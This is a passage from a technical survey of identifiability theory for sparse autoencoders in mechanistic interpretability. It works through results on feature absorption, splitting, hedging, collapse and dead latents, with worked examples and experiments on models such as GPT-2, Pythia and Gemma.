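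In another of their examples, the single-pass encoder causes the error. When three atoms at 120° to each other have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the encoder outputs the code $(0.3, 0, 0)$, which reconstructs the activation badly, although $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ would reconstruct it exactly.

Cui and colleagues make two further claims that are too broad. The first, that $D^\top$ remains optimal at every level of sparsity if the overlapping atoms form opposite pairs or regular polygons, is true of opposite pairs but not of the triangle. Four latents along $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$ reconstruct every point of the plane exactly, which $D^\top$ fails to do for the triangle. The second claim is that in the sparse limit $D^\top$ is the only optimum, apart from reordering, when there are as many latents as features. This fails when the true features are those same four directions, because rotating all four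 latents by 45° still gives zero error, but no latent then matches any feature. Their proof works through two perpendicular features in two dimensions, where no such rotation is possible, and then extends the conclusion to all arrangements.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), who include Cui, acknowledge the problem in a follow-up, *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their example has four true directions and a rotated set of learned directions with almost no loss. A coherence penalty couldn't help here, because the learned directions have exactly the same angles between them as the true ones. A sparsity penalty could, because each feature now makes two latents fire at 0.71, which raises the L1 norm from 1 to 1.41.

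Training can also stop short of the best solution. In an example by Tang and colleagues, each data point contains one of two perpendicular features, and the SAE has two latents. Although the true atoms have coherence zero, one latent has collapsed, firing for both features with the decoder vector $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the other is dead. No other decoder is better with this encoder, and no other encoder is better with this decoder and firing pattern, so an optimiser that alternates between the two makes no progress.

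### An unknown number of features

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features per input and don't assume that anyone knows how many features there are. They write the data as $X = HV$. Each row of $X$ is an activation, each row of $V$ is one of $q$ true features, and $H$ holds the strengths, which are never negative. Their identifiability theorem has four main conditions:

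- Each activation contains at most $s$ features, and $s$ stays constant as $q$ grows.
- When a feature is present, its average strength isn't close to zero.
- Features rarely occur together. Among the activations that contain feature $i$, the share that also contain feature $j$ is far below $1/\sqrt q$, for every $i$ and $j$.
- The features are incoherent: the cosine between any two tends to zero.

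Any other factorisation of the same data that meets these conditions has at least $q$ features, which fall into $q$ separate groups. Each group has a weighted sum, with no negative weights, that points almost exactly along one true feature. The definition therefore allows splitting, since a group may have several members.

The proof shows that $H$ has an approximate inverse, a matrix $A$ with $AH \approx I$, so $AX \approx V$. Roughly, averaging all the activations that contain "French" leaves mainly the "French" direction, because every other feature appears in at most a tiny share of them.

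This makes the co-occurrence condition essential, and it is very strict. With 65,536 features, the threshold $1/\sqrt q$ is about 0.4%, whereas "short" shares 100% of its occurrences with "starts with S". In the group's simulations with 256 features, the share of features recovered dropped sharply as the largest overlap approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%, so the threshold seems to matter for training as well as for the proof.

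The theorem also requires the rival dictionaries to satisfy the four conditions. Duplicates violate incoherence, and fragments of a feature that always fire together violate the co-occurrence condition. Since the theorem excludes both by assumption, it does not show that training would avoid them.

Chen and colleagues propose finding the features with bias adaptation, which replaces the sparsity penalty with direct control over how often each latent fires. The algorithm counts firings over a stretch of data, lowers the bias of any latent that exceeds a target frequency, and raises the bias of latents that almost never fire. Gradient descent adjusts the other parameters to reduce the reconstruction error. The practical version gives groups of latents different targets, by default from 10% to 0.1%, so that some represent mainly common features and others mainly rare ones.

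Their training theorem covers a simplified version with tied weights and one fixed bias. It also assumes that the features have random Gaussian directions and occur about equally often, and that each latent's output is so small that the latents don't affect one another. Under these assumptions, with high probability, every feature gets a latent whose cosine similarity with it approaches 1, and the number of training steps this takes doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

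The proof concerns a latent that starts, by chance, closer to one feature than to any other. Its negative bias makes it fire mainly on inputs where that feature is strong. Each gradient step moves the latent towards a weighted average of those inputs. Because they have little in common except the feature, the latent becomes better aligned with it, and the next average is even closer to the feature. Arora and colleagues' algorithm uses the same idea to group samples that share an atom.

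Waiting for a lucky start requires an enormous number of latents, about

$$m \ge q\,(1/p)^{1/h^2},$$

where $p$ is the target frequency and $h$ is the feature's typical strength in a code of length one. If $s$ features are equally strong, $1/h^2 = s$. For 384 features, three of them active at once, and a target of 1%, the formula requires nearly 400 million latents. The simulations at that size used 1,024. The difference arises because real latents do affect one another: once one of them has learned a feature, the feature drops out of the reconstruction error and no longer attracts the rest. The proof leaves this effect out. It guarantees a latent for every feature, but it is compatible with thousands of duplicates of each.

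In practice an SAE may have too few latents rather than too many. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that a dictionary with $m$ latents can still recover the most common features. Their theorem applies to dictionaries that have the right number of active atoms, no small sets of nearly dependent atoms, and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. Such a dictionary recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the guarantee covers about $\sqrt m$ features, or 256 for 65,536 latents, ignoring constants. In their simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger fraction. The proof again requires that, for any two features, each occurs without the other in some minimum share of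 cases.

### The same dictionary and the same codes

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) compares two runs with each other instead of with the true features. The runs agree if a single reordering of the latents, with sign changes allowed, brings their dictionaries close together and also brings their codes close together for almost all inputs.

The codes need a separate check because they can be ambiguous even when the dictionary is fixed. Take four atoms in a plane: $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, and the vectors $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$ scaled to length one. The activation $(1,1)$ is the sum of the first pair with strengths of 1 each, and also of the second pair with strengths of about 0.75 each. Both codes are exact and use two atoms. The impossibility theorem of Nelson and colleagues generalises this construction. It shows that there is a dictionary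 for which every continuous encoder with at most $k$ active latents has an alternative that is equally accurate everywhere but uses different latents on some inputs, provided that the data involve the ambiguous plane at all. Two training runs could therefore learn the same atoms but use different latents to describe the same input. The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but not that training produces them.

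To rule out the ambiguity, Nelson and colleagues relax the classical restricted isometry property so that it covers only the sets of atoms that arise in the data, rather than every small set. Let $U$ be the union of the supports of two independently drawn inputs, and let $D_U$ contain the atoms in $U$. The dictionary has the approximate restricted isometry property at level $\delta$ if, for almost every such pair and all coefficients $c$ on $U$, $\|D_Uc\|_2^2$ lies between $(1-\delta)\|c\|_2^2$ and $(1+\delta)\|c\|_2^2$.

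The definition uses pairs of supports because the difference between two codes can involve all the atoms of both. To measure how far a set is from perpendicular, they average the squared deviations from 1 of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G_U = D_U^\top D_U$:

$$R(U) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i}(\lambda_i - 1)^2 = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(G_U^2)}{|U|} - 1.$$

For atoms of length one, this equals the sum of $\langle d_i, d_j\rangle^2$ over all ordered pairs of different atoms in $U$, divided by $|U|$. It therefore measures average coherence within a set determined by the data.

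The relaxed property still constrains every pair of latents that fire with positive probability. Because the two inputs are independent, any two such latents appear together in some union, even if they never fire on the same input. Setting $c$ to 1 on one latent and to $\pm1$ on the other shows that the absolute cosine of their atoms is at most $\delta$, so $\delta$ is at least the mutual coherence of the live atoms. Two base64 latents with the same atom, one for e-mails and one for web pages, violate the property for every $\delta < 1$. The relaxation helps only with larger sets, most of which never arise. The average $R$ can also be small when two atoms are nearly parallel. If two of 80 atoms are 10° apart and all other pairs are perpendicular, $R$ is only 0.024, but $\delta$ is at least 0.985.

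The near-identifiability theorem applies to two SAEs that both have the approximate property with $\delta < 1$ and reconstruct every input to within a small error $\varepsilon$. After reordering, each atom of one dictionary differs from its partner in the other by at most

$$2\left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\frac{2\sqrt k\,\varepsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \Big(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^2},$$

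where $\zeta$ measures how varied the codes on a given support are. A similar bound holds for the codes, and both tend to zero with $\varepsilon$.

The proof first matches supports and then atoms. If $k$ varied inputs share one support in the first SAE and one in the second, the two supports span nearly the same subspace, because both SAEs reconstruct the inputs well. When two supports in the first SAE share only the atom $d_i$, their subspaces meet in the line through $d_i$, and the matching subspaces in the second SAE must meet in a line close to it. The atom on that line is the match for $d_i$. Once the atoms match, the approximate property implies that the codes match too.

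The variety assumption in the first version was too weak to ensure that the varied inputs share a support in the second SAE as well as in the first, which the proof requires. Nelson and colleagues found the mistake while translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The repaired version requires the codes on each support to fill a region of positive volume. Lean verified the central argument and the bounds, but not the step that derives the varied inputs from the new assumption.

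The theorem also requires a far smaller reconstruction error than current SAEs achieve. The error must satisfy $\varepsilon \le \zeta(1-\delta)\alpha/(8\sqrt k(\alpha+2))$, where $\zeta$ can't exceed the length of the codes. With $k = 40$, the error would have to be below 0.7% of the length of the longest activation, even if the atoms were perpendicular. The SAEs that the group trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, have a typical error of about 40%.

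### A child feature that never fires alone

The step from supports to atoms depends on an assumption that Nelson and colleagues call sufficient richness. For every latent, the data must include two supports that have only that latent in common. Suppose an SAE has correct latents for "starts with S" (the parent) and for the part specific to "short" (the child). The child fires only when the parent does, so any two supports that contain the child also contain the parent. The assumption therefore fails, and the theorem doesn't apply. This is true even if the two atoms are perpendicular, with $\delta = 0$ for the pair, because the failure comes entirely from co-occurrence.

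The theorem's conclusion fails here too, since more than one dictionary fits such data, as the absorption example showed. Let $a_p$ and $a_c$ be the parent and child directions, with strengths $z_p$ and $z_c$. An identity in Peng and colleagues gives a whole family of such dictionaries, one for each $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$z_pa_p + z_ca_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p).$$

The child atom and the parent's strengths change with $\lambda$, but the latents fire on exactly the same inputs. If the true directions are perpendicular and $\lambda = \tfrac12$, the new child atom has cosine $-0.45$ with the parent, which is well within the approximate property. Two runs could end with different values of $\lambda$ and meet every assumption except richness. A coherence penalty would push training toward the $\lambda$ that makes the atoms perpendicular, which is wrong if the true directions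 have a cosine of 0.5.

The richness assumption also applies to the latents an SAE has learned, not to the true features. If absorption stops the parent latent from firing whenever the child latent fires, the child can appear without the parent, and the assumption may hold. The theorem could then guarantee that runs agree even when they all contain the same absorbed latent.

For hierarchies, Peng and colleagues therefore prove a result only about when latents fire, not about the directions of their atoms. They consider families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. The strengths of parent and child must also vary enough that one composite latent can't replace both. Under the same restrictions on the dictionary as before, each sufficiently common family gets one latent per feature, which fires on almost the same inputs as that feature.

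## Proofs that sparsity itself favours splitting and absorption

Reconstruction can't identify the true dictionary among those that fit a hierarchy of features. A sparsity penalty distinguishes between them, but it favours the wrong one. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors for a parent and a child feature, and suppose that the child occurs only with the parent. Ignoring other features, an activation that contains either of them is $p$ or $p+c$. Representing $p+c$ with the true atoms takes two latents with a total strength of 2. If the composite $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ replaces $c$, it takes only one latent, with a strength of about 1.41.

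| Dictionary | L1 norm for $p$ | L1 norm for $p+c$ | Active latents for $p+c$ | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ (true) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ (absorbed) | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |

Both dictionaries have two atoms and reconstruct the inputs perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. The absorbed dictionary has the lower loss whether the penalty is on the L1 norm or on the number of active latents. In a TopK SAE, the composite atom instead frees one of the $k$ places for another feature. If parent and child occur together on a fraction $q$ of inputs, absorption lowers an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ by $0.59\lambda q$. A coherence penalty would have to exceed that amount to reverse this ordering.

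No larger dictionary can lower the L1 norm further. Atoms of length one can't add up to a vector longer than the sum of their strengths, so an exact code for $x$ has an L1 norm of at least $\|x\|$, which is 1.41 for $x = p+c$. The SAE's crude encoder doesn't explain the absorption either, since with encoder rows $p-c$ and $\sqrt2\,c$ and no biases, it produces exactly the absorbed code in a single pass.

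Chanin and colleagues had already shown that absorption lowers the loss when one feature implies another. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a stronger result from MAIS, Lionel Levine's research agenda on superposition. According to this result, when two features are nested and the solver is exact, the best dictionary consists of the parent and the normalised joint direction, as in the table.

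The absorbed dictionary uses fewer active latents only if the strengths of the two features are in a fixed ratio. If an activation is $ap + bc$ with $a > b$, the absorbed dictionary also needs two latents, with strengths $a-b$ and $\sqrt2\,b$. Its L1 norm is still lower, at $a + 0.41b$ instead of $a+b$. If the child can be up to twice as strong as the parent, the composite has to point closer to $c$, and the norm becomes $a + 0.62b$. The saving in L1 norm disappears only as the limit on the child's relative strength goes to infinity.

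The same arithmetic favours splitting. Suppose that the parent $p$ always occurs with exactly one of two children, $c_1$ or $c_2$, which are perpendicular to it and to each other. The true dictionary has three atoms and encodes every such input with an L1 norm of 2. The two atoms $(p+c_1)/\sqrt2$ and $(p+c_2)/\sqrt2$, which have cosine 0.5, reduce the norm to 1.41 and leave no latent for the parent. If the parent sometimes occurs without either child, an atom $p$ stays in the dictionary but is active only on those inputs, which is absorption again. Composition, by contrast, takes extra atoms (nine instead of six for the colours and shapes), so the objective favours it only if the dictionary has latents to spare.

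### Which atoms can coexist at an optimum

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that the atoms of every optimal dictionary must satisfy, without assuming anything about how the data arose. The setting is the L1 objective with an exact solver, strengths that are never negative, and a free bias. For two latents with strengths $f_1$ and $f_2$, whose atoms have cosine $\cos\theta$, the condition is

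$$\min_{f_1=0}\frac{f_2}{\mathbb{E}[f_2]} \;\le\; 1-\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{f_1=0}\frac{f_2}{\mathbb{E}[f_2]},$$

and the same with the latents exchanged. The minimum and maximum run only over inputs on which latent 1 is silent. In words, latent 2 must still vary widely enough while latent 1 is off, and how widely depends on the angle between the atoms.

The reason is a small transfer between the latents, which is the identity from Peng and colleagues run in the opposite direction:

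$$f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 = (f_1 - \varepsilon f_2)\,d_1 + f_2\,(d_2+\varepsilon d_1).$$

The new second atom has length about $1+\varepsilon\cos\theta$, so rescaling it to unit length raises the activation of latent 2 by that factor. On average, the L1 norm falls by $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[f_2](1-\cos\theta)$. However, $f_1-\varepsilon f_2$ is negative wherever latent 2 fires without latent 1. Raising latent 1 by a constant on every input can fix this, with the bias cancelling the effect on the reconstruction. The constant must be $\varepsilon$ times the largest value of $f_2$ when latent 1 is inactive. If this adds less to the L1 norm than the transfer removes, the dictionary wasn't optimal, which gives the upper bound. A transfer in the opposite direction gives the lower bound.

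With more than two latents, the single number $1-\cos\theta$ becomes a list with one entry for each of the other atoms. This list must be a weighted average of the codes that occur while the latent in question is inactive, with each strength again divided by its mean. Equivalently, the list must lie in the convex hull of these rescaled codes.

Let latent 1 be a parent and latent 2 its child. The child is inactive whenever the parent is, so both bounds are zero and the only permitted angle is zero. Separate parent and child atoms are therefore never optimal, whatever the angle between them. The transfer needs no correcting constant, and it keeps lowering the sparsity penalty until the parent's strength reaches zero on some of the child's inputs. In the worked example this happens at $\varepsilon = 1$, when the child atom has become the composite.

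Mutually exclusive categories pass easily. While one is silent, the others still take their full range. If category $j$ is present on a share $q_j$ of inputs, always with the same strength, and some inputs contain no category at all, the condition for category $k$ is

$$\sum_{j\neq k} q_j\,(1-\cos\theta_{kj}) \le 1.$$

Perpendicular atoms always satisfy this condition. Atoms at any angle to one another satisfy it if the other categories together make up at most half of the inputs. Splitting and absorption are stable because both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. After absorption, the "starts with S" latent effectively stands for words that start with S and have no latent of their own.

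If the dictionary is too small to include the child, the child's direction still contaminates the parent atom. Dorrell's corresponding condition on reconstruction errors implies that an optimal "dog" atom must include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two are perpendicular. If $p$ and $p+c$ are equally common and the dictionary has one atom and no bias, the atom with the smallest squared error has cosine 0.85 with $p$.

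The pairwise condition is much less informative about hierarchies with exceptions. Suppose the child occurs with the parent on a share $q$ of inputs and alone on a share $r$. Mixing a small amount $\varepsilon$ of $p$ into the child atom reduces the penalty by about $\lambda q\varepsilon$ and adds a squared error of about $r\varepsilon^2$ on the exceptions, so the best amount is roughly $\lambda q/(2r)$. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and the child is alone in a fifth of its occurrences, this amount is 0.2. The child atom then contains part of the parent, yet both latents can pass the pairwise test because the child fires at full strength without the parent.

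### The test on GPT-2 small

Dorrell checked the condition on a public SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The test used about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, the web pages on which the SAE was trained. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, again with no violations. Dorrell also found none when searching sets of up to 100 latents, but that search tried only 25 latents as the silent one.

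Applying the same SAE to other layers did produce violations, all strict hierarchies: 146 pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and three at layer 10. One parent latent was in 18 of the 22 pairs at layer 6. On the SAE's own layer, this latent fires on 6–38% of tokens at each of the first 40 positions of a text. At layer 6 it fired on every token at those positions, so other latents that respond only to early tokens became its children.

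Pairwise violations appeared in French and German Wikipedia and in computer code, but not in other English text. One latent that responds to foreign words in English text fires so often on French Wikipedia that it is active every time a latent for words like "as" fires. On the English training data, the grammatical latents in these violations almost always fire without the foreign-word latent, in one case on 2,115 of 2,129 occasions.

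These violations show that a dictionary can fail the condition, and that the SAE's latents avoid strict hierarchies on text like its training data, as the theory predicts for language, which is full of hierarchies. But the condition is easy to satisfy. A latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens at constant strength has a mean of 0.005 times that strength, while $1-\cos\theta$ is at most 2, so one token on which the child fires without the parent, at 1% of its usual strength, is enough to satisfy the upper bound. The test therefore can't distinguish a dictionary that has absorbed its hierarchies from one whose parent and child latents are separate but slightly noisy.

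### Very wide dictionaries

The bound on the L1 norm also implies that, with unlimited latents, the best solution splits features until each input has one latent aligned with it. Once the bias $b$ is subtracted, an exact code has an L1 norm of at least $\|x-b\|$, and it reaches that minimum only if all its active atoms point along $x-b$. Inputs on the same ray from the bias can share an atom. Dorrell shows that the narrowest dictionary with the lowest possible loss has one atom for each ray needed to reach all the data, except points within $\lambda/2$ of the bias, which need no latent. For a small penalty, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

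A line has only two rays, so a quantity that varies along one dimension needs at most two latents, with opposite atoms. One latent is enough if the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs. Dorrell uses this to explain the opposite pairs of frequently active latents that Sun and colleagues found in SAEs on Gemma 2. Such a pair is optimal even though it has the maximum coherence of 1.

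In higher dimensions the number of rays usually has no limit. If the strengths in $ap+bc$ vary continuously, every ratio $b/a$ defines a new ray, and splitting could continue until neighbouring atoms were nearly identical. But the benefit of adding an atom shrinks quickly as its neighbours get closer together. For an activation halfway between two atoms 45° apart, a dedicated atom lowers the L1 norm by about 8%. If the two atoms are only 10° apart, it lowers the norm by 0.4%. In a dictionary of ordinary size, using that atom for another frequent combination usually lowers the L1 norm more, so this argument gives little reason to expect atoms with a cosine of 0.98 or more.

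The encoder can stop splitting earlier. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a ReLU latent fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore single out a set of activations only if the convex hull of that set doesn't meet the convex hull of the rest. For example, activations might lie on three rays in a plane, at 0°, 45° and 90°, with lengths between 1 and 2 on each. The point $(1,1)$ on the middle ray is halfway between $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ on the outer rays, so no ReLU latent can fire on the middle ray alone. Whether a TopK latent fires also depends on the other latents, so it doesn't face this restriction. In principle, splitting can therefore go further in a TopK SAE than in a ReLU SAE. These results show which latents could exist, but not which ones training finds.

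### Parent atoms that replace their children

A large enough penalty on active latents can also remove the children instead of the parent. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) models a family such as fruits with a parent direction $v$ and child vectors $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$. The directions $v, r_1, r_2, \dots$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and $\alpha$ measures how much the children differ. Several children can be active at once. With $k$ active, the activation is $kv$ plus $\alpha$ times the sum of their $r_i$. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent.

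A dictionary of children reconstructs the activation exactly with $k$ latents and costs $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent uses one latent and misses everything specific to the children, at a cost of $\alpha^2k + \lambda$. The parent is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For three active children and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is $\lambda = 0.375$. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the loss is 0.9 with the children and 1.05 with the parent, so using the children gives the lower loss. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the losses are 1.5 and 1.25, so using the parent gives the lower loss.

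*HiPACE* calls this "absorption", but Chanin and colleagues used the word for the reverse, where a specific latent represents the parent feature in place of the parent latent. In *HiPACE*, the specific latents disappear and one shared direction represents them all, which is closer to collapse. The conditions also differ. When only one child is active, the parent is never the better choice, since it uses as many latents and adds an error. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to "short" and "starts with S" on a token that contains a single word. It also leaves out composite atoms. A dictionary with one atom for each combination of children would be better than both dictionaries, with a single active latent and no error, although a family of eight has 255 combinations.

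On synthetic data, the penalty at which the parent began to give the lower loss on half of the samples was within about 5% of the formula's prediction in all 30 settings. This check compared the losses of the two given dictionaries without any training, so it confirms little more than the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test. In 12 of 16 settings, the switch came within one step of the predicted number of active latents. The other four, all with families of 16 children, kept a parent atom together with atoms for the differences between children. In the calculation with a penalty per latent, such a mixture never has a lower loss than both pure dictionaries.

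The group then tested a public TopK SAE on Pythia-160m, using 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Their preregistered measure was the share of a family's words on which the same latent was the most active. Families with a higher estimated threshold should have had a lower share, with a rank correlation of $-0.6$ or below, but the correlation was $+0.41$. Family size dominated the measure, because the chance level for a family of $K$ words is about $1/K$. The estimated threshold also depended on family size, which was used as a proxy for the number of active children. After the group subtracted the chance level, the correlations were close to zero.

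Zhang, Yuan and colleagues then used the same families to develop a different measure, which is how much better the decoder vectors match the family's shared direction than its children's directions. They fixed this measure before scoring new families. With family size held constant, its correlation with the threshold was $-0.61$ on 75 new families at layer 6 and $-0.91$ on 41 at layer 11, and random groupings of words didn't reproduce this. The pattern therefore holds for new words, but it is weak evidence for the threshold itself, because nobody varied the penalty and families whose members are more alike might match a shared direction better under any penalty. Adding the parent direction to the model's activations also raised the scores of words for the parent category by exactly as much as adding a child direction did.

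### Poor solutions that training can get stuck in

In the worked example, better optimisation would make absorption more likely, because absorption is the best solution. Other faults can arise because training stops too early. Tang and colleagues study this with a loss that has no sparsity penalty and covers only inputs with one active feature. For a fixed pattern of which features activate which latents, the loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and vice versa, a property they call piecewise biconvexity. The earlier example of a collapsed latent with a dead neighbour is a spurious partial minimum, a poor solution that cannot be improved by adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder without changing the pattern.

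Their theorem is too strong as stated, because it covers every achievable pattern in which each feature activates exactly one latent and some latent serves several features. Such a minimum doesn't always exist. Suppose two perpendicular features of equal strength share a latent, and the first is twice as common as the second. If the decoder vector has components $u$ and $v$ along them, the best encoder responds to them in the ratio $u:v$, and the best decoder for those responses has components in the ratio $2u:v$. Each round of refitting the encoder and then the decoder doubles the ratio, so the latent ends up representing only the first feature. The two features stay in balance only when they contribute equally to the loss, as in the example.

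When features have a positive cosine, however, the latent they share converges to a compromise between them, and a dead neighbouring latent receives no gradient that would revive it. Training can therefore get stuck with similar features collapsed, even when the dictionary has enough latents for all of them. The coherence of the true directions matters directly in this case.

Tang and colleagues also explain absorption as a partial minimum, which seems to conflict with its being optimal. They prove that if one latent can fire for all breeds of dog, then one latent can fire for all but one breed while a second fires for the remaining breed. This shows that an encoder can produce the absorbed pattern, but it doesn't show that the pattern is worse than the alternative. Suppose there are four equally common breeds with directions $(p+c_i)/\sqrt2$. A single latent for all of them leaves a total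 squared error of 1.5, the absorbed pattern leaves 1, and one latent per breed leaves none. Each step away from the general latent therefore reduces reconstruction error, even without a sparsity penalty.

| Fault | Is it part of the best solution? | Can training get stuck in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting and absorption | Yes, when features form a hierarchy | Possibly, but even perfect optimisation would produce them |
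| Composition | Yes, if there are latents to spare | Not the main cause |
| Duplicates | Allowed but not rewarded: sharing one direction's work costs nothing extra in L1 | Yes, since nothing pushes the copies apart |
| Collapse | Only with too few latents or a high price on each active one | Yes, especially when the true directions are similar |
| Dead latents | Only when another active latent would not lower the loss | Yes, since a silent ReLU passes back no gradient |

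Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the final loss was lower when they reset dead latents after the first 5,000 of 30,000 steps. This suggests that the dead latents were a failure of training, though it doesn't show whether the revived ones learned true features.

Training may not find the best solution for hierarchical features. Plascencia trained 3,500 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 features, nested to varying degrees, and none recovered the whole dictionary or learned an atom that met the criterion for a merged pair. The proof for two features assumes an exact solver, so the difference between the proof and these results could come from the encoder, the larger number of features or the path training took.

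## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

In a synthetic experiment, the researcher chooses the feature directions and the rules by which features occur, generates activations from them, and trains an SAE on those activations alone. The researcher can then compare every learned atom with the true directions and every firing with the true code. If the SAE misses features, nonlinear representation can't be the reason, because each feature is a single direction by construction. The researcher can also change one property of the data at a time to see which faults it causes.

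Success is harder to interpret. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how often they occur together or how close their directions are, so it is unclear how closely a synthetic data generator resembles one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore treat their benchmark as a lower bound, reasoning that an architecture that fails on truly linear features is very unlikely to work on a real model.

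### Perpendicular features in a hierarchy

*Broken Latents* summarises the simplest experiment on absorption, which trains an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovers all four features when they are independent, but if a child feature occurs only with its parent, training produces the absorbed dictionary. The composite latent then fires at 1.42, almost exactly the $\sqrt2$ that the two-feature calculation gives. The true directions have zero coherence and the SAE has the right number of latents, so the hierarchy alone is enough to cause absorption.

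Absorption can also be partial. If the parent's strength varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the parent latent fires at 0.20 when both features have strength 1, at 0.10 when the parent's strength falls to 0.9, and not at all when it falls to 0.75. The composite atom evidently contains about 0.8 units of the parent for each unit of the child, and the parent latent supplies only the remainder. The parent latent can therefore fire weakly even when the parent feature has its typical strength.

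The hierarchy does not have to be strict either. Suppose the child occurs without the parent 5% of the time. With an L1 coefficient of 0.005, the parent latent still fires when both features are present, but at 0.61 instead of 1. With a coefficient of 0.02, it does not fire on those inputs, and the composite latent also fires when the child is alone, at 0.70, which adds half a unit of the absent parent to the reconstruction.

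Absorption requires the parent latent's encoder to subtract the child feature while its decoder doesn't. Tying the weights, so that the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, makes this impossible. A tied SAE recovered the true features in the four-feature experiment. It also recovered ten features in nine dimensions, where the true directions had cosines of about ±0.1, although the reconstruction was no longer exact. But when the same researchers trained tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, they found something like absorption, and returned to synthetic data to find out why.

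### Too many latents, or too few

The experiments with tied weights had one latent per feature, which no one can arrange for a language model. *Broken Latents* varies the width. With eight latents for four independent, perpendicular features, an untied SAE learned all four features, a duplicate of one of them, and a composite latent for two features that happened to fire together. The other two latents died. Three of the six faults therefore appeared without any coherence or correlation among the features, because there were more latents than features. A tied SAE learned the four features and left the other four latents dead.

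Tied weights don't help when the SAE is too narrow. In another experiment, five latents had to represent 20 perpendicular features. When the features were independent, both kinds of SAE learned the five that contribute most to the squared length of the activations. The researchers then made feature 12 occur whenever feature 5 or feature 7 did. The tied SAE's latents for features 5 and 7 now each contained some of feature 12 and a negative amount of the other feature.

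These faulty atoms were still perpendicular to each other. If the two atoms are $f_5 + af_{12} - bf_7$ and $f_7 + af_{12} - bf_5$, up to length, their inner product is $a^2 - 2b$, which is zero when $b = a^2/2$. The negative parts cancel the overlap that feature 12 creates. *Broken Latents* points out that a coherence penalty would therefore not correct these atoms. Penalizing latents that fire well below their usual maximum did restore the true features, but the researchers couldn't get this penalty to work well on real models.

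Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this fault and reduced it to a single latent and two perpendicular features. Feature 1 is the more common one, so the latent ought to represent it and ignore feature 2. Suppose that the latent fires exactly when feature 1 is present. The decoder bias that minimises the squared error then contains feature 2 in proportion to how often it occurs while the latent is silent. The best decoder vector is

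$$f_1 + \big[P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)\big]\,f_2.$$

The bracket is zero for independent features, positive for positively correlated ones and negative for features that tend to exclude each other. The experiments agree in all three cases. With independent features, the latent learned feature 1 exactly and the bias contained feature 2 at strength 0.2, which was its frequency. With features that tend to exclude each other, the latent contained a negative amount of feature 2. When feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, on a fifth of the inputs containing feature 1, the latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. This is slightly more than the formula's 0.2 because the encoder also detects feature 2, so the latent fires more strongly when both are present.

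A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only for positively correlated features without a hierarchy. In that case, a latent that includes feature 2 also fires on inputs where feature 2 appears alone, and those extra firings increase the penalty. With a second latent, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
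| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Relation between features | Hierarchy, at least approximately | Any correlation |
| Effect on a general latent | Encoder subtracts the specific feature; decoder stays correct | Encoder and decoder both include the other feature |
| In a wider SAE | Worse | Better |

Narrowing an SAE to avoid absorption increases hedging, so no dictionary size is safe from both. To test whether hedging occurs in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. They measured how far the old decoder vectors moved along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. If a new latent takes over a feature that an old one had mixed in, the old one should lose that component. On Gemma 2 2B, this movement was much larger for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above the random level at 65,536.

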